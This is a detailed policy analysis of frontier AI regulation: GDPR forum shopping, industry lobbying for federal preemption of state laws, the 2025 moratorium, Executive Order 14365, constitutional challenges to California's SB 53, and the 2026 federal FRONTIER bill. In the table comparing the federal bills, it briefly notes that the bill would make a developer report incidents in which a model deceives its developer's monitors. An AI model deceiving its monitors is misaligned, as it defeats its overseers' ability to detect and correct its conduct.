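The best-known European example of this problem is data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European base in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. It investigates and drafts a decision, other national regulators can object, and a board of all the regulators settles any dispute.

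A company can change its regulator within days by moving legal responsibility to an office in another country. In January 2019 France fined Google €50 million. France could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data processing in question. Google transferred that control to the Irish office the same week.

Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, when the company had no EU base, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became the lead regulator. OpenAI then no longer faced a separate case in each country, though it may well have had other reasons to choose Dublin.

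Critics accused Ireland of being slow and lenient. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Other regulators also forced Ireland to impose much larger fines than it had proposed.

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, on transparency, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, on advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
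| Facebook, on data transfers to the US, May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

Defenders of Ireland's regulator note that it has imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, more than any other country's, although appeals have delayed payment of most of it. The regulator has argued that large cases need careful procedure to survive in court, and that it settles many complaints without a formal decision. Its record has also improved. No other regulator objected to its draft decision when it fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, which address the complaint about delay more directly than the one about leniency.

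Much of the total exists because other countries insisted, so it is weak evidence against the charge of leniency. It does show that the GDPR has a way to correct for a weak lead regulator.

Frontier developers cannot choose their supervisor by choosing a member state, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state, but the Commission's AI Office supervises it whichever state it picks. The drawback is that no board of national regulators can overrule the AI Office if it is too lenient.

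Companies have more choice with other AI systems. A company that sells its product in Germany cannot avoid the German authority by moving to another member state. But it may be able to choose among regulatory sandboxes, programs in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of a system before it goes on sale. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act during the program. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will look for the least stringent sandboxes, and recommends that member states coordinate through the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on experience with other kinds of regulation.

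### Choosing which voluntary rules to follow

Voluntary rules let developers choose which commitments to accept, and developers have been selective. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Signing brought some benefit, since the European Commission promised to work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that adhered to the Code. In the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to CSIS.

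Developers do little harm by choosing between voluntary commitments as long as their legal duties stay in place. Meta, for example, still has to obey the AI Act. The risk grows when a legislature lets a voluntary commitment replace its own rules, as OpenAI asked California to do in 2025.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February 2026, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms from its model unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

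The developer would thus have gained protection from lawsuits by picking the easiest of three routes. If the federal agreement had required only a few tests, the EU's stricter requirements would have mattered little, because no developer would have had to choose them. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which recognizes only federal rules with an equivalent audit. Developers still have a smaller choice under that law, because they select and pay their own auditors.

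### Asking Washington to take over

Supporters of preemption want the federal government, not the states, to set the rules for frontier AI. AI companies have good arguments for this beyond wanting to avoid regulation. A frontier model is the same in every state, federal agencies have more expertise in weapons and cyberattacks than a state emergency office does, and companies could eventually face different paperwork in each of the fifty states.

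But companies differ on what the federal rule should contain. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also supported preemption for frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal transparency standard and opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering that year.

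Much of the money has gone through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The New Republic describes one of them, Leading the Future, as a "hundred-million-dollar super PAC" backed by leaders of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its donors include the firm itself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The table gives the sums that the main groups had announced or the press had reported by February 2026.

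| Main funders | Group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national rule in place of separate state laws |
| Meta | Several committees of its own | $65 million committed | Election of state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million donated | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |

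Leading the Future's side had far more money at that point, though Public First Action was still raising funds from other donors. The totals also combine spending to change states' own decisions with spending to move decisions to the federal level. Meta's committees worked on state elections, which is the first kind and closer to ordinary lobbying. Leading the Future did both. A group linked to it began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy in late 2025, and the super PAC named as its first target Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

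A company that asks for federal preemption of state AI laws is forum shopping if it wants a weaker rule rather than just a single one. A company that would accept a federal law as strict as the state laws is mainly trying to avoid duplication, while one that offers voluntary cooperation in return for preemption is looking for a more lenient government. This distinction became easier to test in June 2026, when a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft federal AI bill. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry opposition shows that at least part of the industry does not want just any national rule.

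SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a defense contract that prohibited publishing certain test results could override the developer's duty under SB 53 to publish them. A developer might seek such terms to avoid the state's requirements, though no such case is publicly known.

### What developers have done and what critics only fear

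Developers have chosen which voluntary rules to accept and have spent heavily to move decisions from the states to Washington. They have also withheld products from Europe, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. Warnings that developers would leave California because of SB 53 have not come true so far, nor have predictions that they would seek out the EU country with the most lenient AI sandbox. Companies could come under Ireland's regulator for personal data by basing their EU operations there, but developers of frontier models cannot choose their regulator this way.

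This pattern fits the way the laws work, because a developer cannot easily give up its customers but can try to change which government makes the rules for serving them. Such a change is also the more serious threat to safety. A developer that moved to Texas would change its own position at most, whereas a weak federal law that displaced the state laws would release every developer from the stricter duties.

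## Attempts to override state laws without a federal replacement

The federal government could also remove the state laws without replacing them, which would leave developers without even the duties a weak federal law would impose. Since May 2025, opponents of state AI regulation have tried this through Congress, federal grants, federal agencies and lawsuits. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had removed any part of a state frontier AI law.

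### Four routes and what each can reach

A **moratorium** bans state laws, or their enforcement, for a set period. Congress can impose one because valid federal statutes override state law, even when they set no rules of their own. In 1998, for example, Congress barred new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal one.

| Route | What it can reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium passed by Congress | Every state law that fits its wording | Needs majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate |
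| Condition on federal money | Only states that want the money | Congress must have authorized the condition, and a state can refuse the money |
| Rule made by a federal agency | State laws that conflict with the rule | Congress must have given the agency power over the subject |
| Lawsuit | Usually one state's law at a time | The law must violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law |

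Overriding several states' laws through lawsuits is also slow. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so an appeals ruling against California's SB 53 would not bind the courts that hear challenges to the other two states' laws. A Supreme Court ruling would bind the courts in all three.

### The moratorium of 2025

On 13 May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee. No state had a frontier AI law yet, but the ban would have made California's SB 53, enacted that September, unenforceable. It would also have applied to much more than frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, found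 that it could affect state laws on consumer protection, children's online safety and governments' own use of AI.

Republicans put the ban in a large tax and budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Provisions in such a bill must concern federal money, so the Senate version tied the ban to grants from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. In the final drafts, only states that took a share of $500 million in new funding would have risked their existing grants.

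Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a compromise that cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The exemptions applied only if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that critics said could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025.

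The margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because many senators who had supported the moratorium voted to delete it once the compromise collapsed. It does show that few of them would defend a ban on state laws with no federal rules attached.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add preemption to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In response, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the move (Weaver and Cease, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). In early December the leaders left preemption out of the defense bill and said they would look for another bill to add it to.

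### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the attempt to override state laws through the defense bill failed. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes "50 different regulatory regimes" and tells federal officials to act against "onerous" state laws until Congress sets a national standard.

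A leaked draft of the executive order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", but the signed order named only a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) concluded that this change made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain".

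The order's exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI limit only the bill that the White House was to recommend to Congress. The order's instructions on lawsuits and grants contain no exemptions, and none of the exempt subjects covers the frontier laws anyway.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general creates a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
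| The Commerce Department lists onerous state laws | 11 March | Still missing in June |
| The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to the listed states | 11 March | About $20 billion still on hold in June |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a disclosure standard for AI that overrides state laws | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list in June |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws | 11 March | Draft published for comment on 1 July |
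| White House advisers recommend a law to Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the delays at Commerce, the FCC and the FTC. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) gives the broadband figure.

The March recommendations asked Congress to replace state laws that "regulate AI development" with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Bonner, Aqua and Tate, 2026, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*). That category would easily include SB 53. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported the plan (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*), but Congress had not enacted it by early December. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a moratorium without a federal replacement even less likely.

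### What the task force has done

The Justice Department first acted against a state AI law in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed two weeks earlier. The suit sought to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI treats groups of people. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one that mainly requires notices to the people affected.

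The Washington Legal Foundation counted the Colorado case as a victory for the task force. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the state had already delayed the law once, and its governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to override it. The FTC's July draft used the Colorado law as its main example even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

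In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party.

By early December there was no public sign that the task force had sued over any of the three frontier laws. Some politicians wanted it to go further. S&P Global reported in March that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, had written a letter criticizing New York's RAISE Act for making the state a "de facto national regulator". The Justice Department is now merging the task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which also handles crimes committed with AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). The merger may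 leave less time for suing states, though the department has not given up that work.

### Why the order does not displace state law

Under the US Constitution, state law ranks below the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only within powers that Congress gave the agency. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot override state law by itself. SB 53 therefore stays in force until Congress or an authorized agency overrides it or a court blocks it. Bullock notes that the order contains no claim to the contrary.

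The FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption but calls the attempt to do it through the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The FTC argues that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers can force a company to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. This argument fits the frontier laws even less well, because they do not dictate a model's answers. A policy statement also only sets out the agency's view. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

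### Whether the government can withhold grants

Bullock thinks the order's funding conditions are the part most likely to affect state legislation. A state that loses money, or waits years for it, may give up a law that no court would have struck down.

The states argue that Congress set a formula for dividing the BEAD money and did not let officials withhold it over unrelated policies. The order claims a connection, saying that varied AI laws threaten broadband projects, but requiring an AI developer to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on laying cable. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law.

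The government has a better defense for broadband money, though. The BEAD statute exempts the program's decisions from the usual ban on arbitrary agency action and lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that these limits do not protect an agency that exceeds its powers. Bullock gives them "at least a decent chance" of succeeding.

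California recently faced a similar choice over its internet rules. The federal government offered it $1.42 billion for broadband on terms that would stop it from enforcing those rules for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. California accepted the money but disputed the terms and said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

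California and New York can afford to lose some grants, but a poorer, more rural state would find it harder, so the threat may do more to deter a fourth or fifth state from passing a frontier law than to remove the existing ones.

### The Commerce Clause argument

The main constitutional claim against the state laws rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict such trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz applied this doctrine to AI in a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The argument against a law such as SB 53 runs as follows:

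1. A state law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).
2. A frontier model is one product for a national market, so a rule in one state affects how a developer works everywhere.
3. The law's safety benefits for the state's own residents are small or speculative.
4. The burden is therefore clearly excessive, and the law is invalid.

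The most important recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about California's pork ban. Farmers in other states would have to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. The producers accepted that the ban treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that it was invalid because in practice it controlled farming in other states, and because its costs outweighed its benefits.

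All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. The Court also dismissed the claim about excessive costs by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Some thought that judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral views, while others found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden on trade. *Ross* made such challenges harder but did not end them, because six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test in some form.

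SB 53 easily passes the discrimination test because it applies equally to developers in San Francisco and Texas, and much of its cost falls on Californian companies. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* reaches the same conclusion about the main state AI laws. The only remaining claim is that these laws place an undue burden on interstate commerce.

That claim looks weaker than the one that failed in *Ross*. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework, whereas the farmers in *Ross* had to rebuild barns. Most large developers had frameworks before the law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's version. A judge would need a strong reason to find a burden "clearly excessive" when companies that bear it supported the law.

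In *Pike*, the Supreme Court also distinguished state safety laws from the law it struck down, which made a grower pack cantaloupes in Arizona. Andreessen Horowitz replies that frontier laws are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that whether they do is a policy judgment for legislatures, and he expects the laws to survive.

Supporters of preemption try to distinguish state AI laws from the pork law in *Ross*. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is more closely connected to interstate trade than pork is. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review replies that modern platforms can adapt their products to each state's rules. This is only partly true of frontier models, because making separate versions is costly. However, the state laws mostly require reports and leave the design of the model to the developer.

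SB 53's main weakness is still its lack of a territorial clause. But a court could stop California from applying the law to a model used only in Texas while letting the state apply it to everyone who sells to Californians.

### The free speech argument

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to compel speech. The executive order invokes this limit in directing the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally require AI companies to disclose information.

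The objection to SB 53 is that it compels speech, and courts usually review such laws strictly. They are more lenient when a business must disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Opponents can argue that a report on catastrophic risk does not qualify, because experts disagree about whether the risk is real. If a court agreed, it would apply strict review, and California would have to show that it had no less intrusive way to protect the public.

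Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California support part of this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The second case is closer to SB 53, which also requires risk assessments.

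In both cases, the court objected to laws that made companies judge the content of lawful speech. A test of whether a model helps a novice make nerve gas concerns a physical danger, and SB 53 lets the company reach its own conclusion about the result. These differences should help California defend the law, though a developer that does not believe in catastrophic risk could still object that the state forces it to discuss the subject in public.

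In a newer case that concerns AI directly, xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling may not show how a challenge to SB 53 would fare, because it was an early decision by a trial court and lists of data sets are more plainly factual than forecasts of catastrophe. Still, xAI has now challenged AI laws in three states, and there is no public sign that it has challenged SB 53.

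A successful free speech claim would probably invalidate only part of a frontier AI law. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is the most vulnerable to such a claim. Incident reporting requirements are less vulnerable because the reports state facts and go to officials, and a ban on punishing whistleblowers does not compel the company to say anything.

### The policy case for removing the laws

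Supporters of a national market argue that AI companies sell across state lines, so fifty legislatures should not each set the terms. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* cites aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as areas where Congress has already overridden state rules. But federal agencies certify aircraft, inspect track and approve medicines, so these examples support a federal safety law better than they support a moratorium on state laws.

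States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a count cited by S&P Global. At most two of them, California's and New York's, were laws on frontier AI, and these two share most of their text. Developers may have good reason to worry about the other laws, or about what future legislatures will add, but that is a reason to limit differences between states, not to abolish the duties they share.

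The most common argument for speed is that if state rules slowed American developers, a Chinese company might build the most capable models first, perhaps with fewer safeguards. This argument counts against the frontier laws only if their duties slow development noticeably, which is unlikely because the paperwork costs the largest developers so little. The laws may help a little in competing with China, since they require large developers to describe how they protect their model weights, which a foreign government might try to steal.

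The executive order also says that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. This is a fair criticism of laws that cover every business using AI, but few start-ups can afford enough computing to reach the frontier laws' threshold, and the revenue test exempts those that do from the heavier duties. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model normally has no duties under the frontier laws.

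Supporters of a moratorium also argue that it would give Congress time to write a good national law. It could instead make such a law less likely, because companies that no longer faced state rules would have less reason to accept federal ones. Ten years is also a very long time in this field, given that OpenAI did not exist ten years before the Senate vote in July 2025.

### What would remain if all three laws fell

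If all three laws were overridden and nothing replaced them, no American law would impose general safety duties on frontier developers. Developers that sell in Europe would still have duties under the AI Act.

| Duty | What would still be mandatory |
|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | Nothing in the US; the EU requires risk assessment and mitigation but seldom makes companies publish a full framework |
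| Test models for catastrophic risk | Only the EU's rules, for models on its market |
| Report serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office; in the US, only reports that other laws require, such as those on data breaches |
| Protect whistleblowers | General employment and whistleblower laws, which may not cover a warning about a danger that is still legal |
| Undergo an independent audit | Nothing |

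General laws would still apply, so California could continue its suit against OpenAI, and prosecutors could still charge a company that committed a crime. But these laws mostly apply after someone has misled or harmed the public, and officials would lose the reports that could warn them earlier.

The federal government could still test models if their developers agreed, or block a model's export in an emergency. Its other expectations are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance telling companies to keep rigorous internal controls over their AI and to find and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department also said in the guidance that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

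## Federal bills that would replace state frontier laws

Congress could also replace the state laws with federal safety duties. Members of both parties proposed this in 2026. The first proposal, a June draft, would have overridden far more than the three frontier laws. By early December, the main bills would have left stricter state laws in force, but Congress had not passed any of these bills.

### Floor, ceiling and one-to-one replacement

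A **federal floor** sets minimum requirements and lets states require more, while a **federal ceiling** forbids states to require more. Under **one-to-one replacement**, federal law displaces only the state duties that it reproduces.

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but Congress could pass a frontier AI law that has no audit requirement or requires an audit every three years.

| Type of federal law | If it requires no audit | If it requires an audit every three years |
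|---|---|---|
| Floor | The Illinois audit continues | The Illinois audit continues every year |
| Ceiling | The Illinois audit ends and nothing replaces it | The federal audit replaces the Illinois one |
| One-to-one replacement | The Illinois audit continues | The federal audit replaces the Illinois one |

One-to-one replacement therefore preserves a state duty that Congress did not address, but not one that Congress copied in a weaker form. States cannot require more than federal law does on any subject that both laws cover. How much a state loses depends on how strong the federal version is and how broadly Congress defines the subject.

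### The June draft and the July bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious proposal on 4 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It was a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Its three-year preemption of state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had favored more oversight, but wrote that the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the draft.

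Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a shorter bill that reworked the draft's frontier provisions.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million in the previous year; heavier duties above $500 million | All frontier developers; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
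| Audits | Every six months, by a licensed auditor, for developers above $500 million | Yearly compliance audit for the middle tier and above; licensed assessors also judge the top tier's safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to order changes or block a model | No power to block a model; courts can order compliance with the act | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
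| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| Effect on state law | Bars laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Bars new obligations on three subjects related to catastrophic risk |
| Duration | The main frontier duties and the preemption end after three years | No end date |

Both texts take much of their content from the state laws and use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike all three state laws, they would require a developer to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. The July bill also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer's monitors, which the June draft left out.

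The July bill measures a developer's size differently from the state laws. A company enters the middle tier if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Under the bill, a laboratory that had raised and spent $3 billion but earned only $60 million would have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. The state laws would place it in their lower tier, which requires neither.

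### Powers that no state has

The strongest new power in the July bill is the emergency order. For example, a licensed assessor might find that a top-tier developer's new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards do not work. If the assessor considers the danger imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order that barred the public from using the model but still allowed vetted laboratories to use it. The order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

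The bill also protects developers by making this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable model off the market in June came with no such hearing or time limit.

Licensed federal assessors would check whether a company kept its own promises, as Illinois auditors will, but they would also judge whether those promises were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could allow considerable risk, since a developer that expected its model to speed up drug discovery could argue that the benefits justified weaker safeguards.

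The consequences of a bad assessment are also uncertain. Bullock objected that under the June draft a developer might not have to do anything meaningful about an auditor's recommendations. The July bill gives the developer 14 days to explain its response and has the assessor judge whether that response is adequate, but it leaves the rules on when a developer must fix a problem to later regulations.

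Both texts shield licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. They rely instead on the threat of revoking an assessor's license, which works only if the government is willing to do so.

### What "specifically regulating the development" means

The June draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on activities at or after deployment.

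According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. He places the June wording between two phrases that courts know. Laws that preempt anything "relating to" a subject reach very far, because a loose connection is enough. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a state law must name the subject to be preempted. He expects courts applying the June wording to look at what a state law does in practice.

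His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that a sales ban was not such a rule, but the Court disagreed because the ban in effect controlled which animals slaughterhouses could process. By the same logic, a state could not get around a federal ban on state rules about training AI models by rewriting them as rules about selling the models.

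This makes the line between development and deployment hard to draw. Suppose a state prohibits companion chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. One company complies by adding a filter to its finished product, which is deployment. Another finds that filters fail and has to retrain its model, which is development. The law could then look like a deployment rule for the first company and a development rule for the second. The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar trouble with laws that require documentation or risk assessments before a company releases a system for uses such as hiring.

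Bullock sorts existing state laws by how likely the June draft was to displace them:

- **Almost certainly displaced:** the three frontier laws, California's law on training-data summaries, the milder law that Colorado adopted in May, and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.
- **Uncertain:** child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, where a company may be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model.

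The distinction is even less clear when a company keeps training a model after releasing it. Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version. A company that updates its public chatbot every month is therefore deploying one version while it develops the next.

Even California's SB 53 has duties on both sides of the line. Its safety framework guides decisions before release, but the transparency report is due at release, and many incidents involve models already in use. Read literally, the June draft might have let California keep some of its incident reporting. A court would have had to go through the law duty by duty, so a single national rule might have come only after years of lawsuits.

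### How the July bill narrowed preemption

The July bill no longer uses the word "development" as the test. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, and incident reports. It expressly preserves general laws, laws that protect minors, and most rules on how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

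This is close to a one-to-one replacement. The Texas and Idaho laws would probably survive. California and Illinois could also keep their special whistleblower protections, because the July bill does not cover that subject. The June draft covered it but protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considered that a serious defect, since a developer could create a grave danger without breaking any law.

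The July bill's wording might even let a state ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. A court could still find that the ban conflicted with the federal system. The June draft counted deciding whether a model was safe to release as development, so it would have ruled out such a ban.

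The July bill would still block state rules for some developers without placing equivalent federal duties on them. Its preemption clause covers developers of any size, but its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $250 million a year on AI development must now publish a safety framework under the state laws. Under the bill, it would have no federal duty to write one because it would have spent only $750 million in three years, and no state could require one.

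This gap could grow because the bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. Each increase would release some developers from federal duties without returning them to state supervision.

The word "new" in the clause is also ambiguous, which Congress could fix with one sentence. It might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that states impose after the bill becomes law. On the second reading, SB 53 would remain in force, which the sponsors plainly did not intend.

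### The bargain

The argument for trading state laws for federal duties goes roughly as follows:

1. AI may create serious national security risks within ten years, and perhaps much sooner, that call for detailed regulation.
2. Only the federal government has the resources and legal authority for that work.
3. An agency needs years to build up expertise, so Congress should start now.
4. Congress will pass a strong frontier law only if the law also limits state regulation.
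5. The federal law would reproduce most of the duties that the states lost.
6. The exchange would therefore make the public safer.

Bullock himself makes the first three points. He thinks rulemaking is a large part of what the public would gain. As he noted, xAI can satisfy California's law with a brief, general framework. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those rules required measurable thresholds, for example, xAI would have to add them.

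The fourth point is a political judgment, and it has looked weaker since November, when bills without such limits began to appear. None of those bills has passed either, so it is too early to call the judgment wrong.

Bullock rejected the June draft mostly because of the fifth point. The draft would have removed laws on subjects such as child safety and offered nothing comparable in return. He was even more worried about its effect on future laws. He sees the current frontier laws as a foundation and expects states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. The draft would have blocked those laws when they might be needed most. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

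Three states enacted frontier laws within ten months, while Congress enacted none. It is therefore reasonable to expect more state laws, and risky to assume that Congress would update a federal law in time. This record weakens the objection that the loss of future state laws is speculative while the federal duties were real.

Bullock was much more positive about the July bill. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions, he calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some changes. Sponsors choose praise for their press releases, but Bullock had publicly opposed the June draft that same month, so his change of mind is good evidence that the narrower preemption mattered. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also found the July bill meaningfully better but said important issues remained.

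### The case for one national standard

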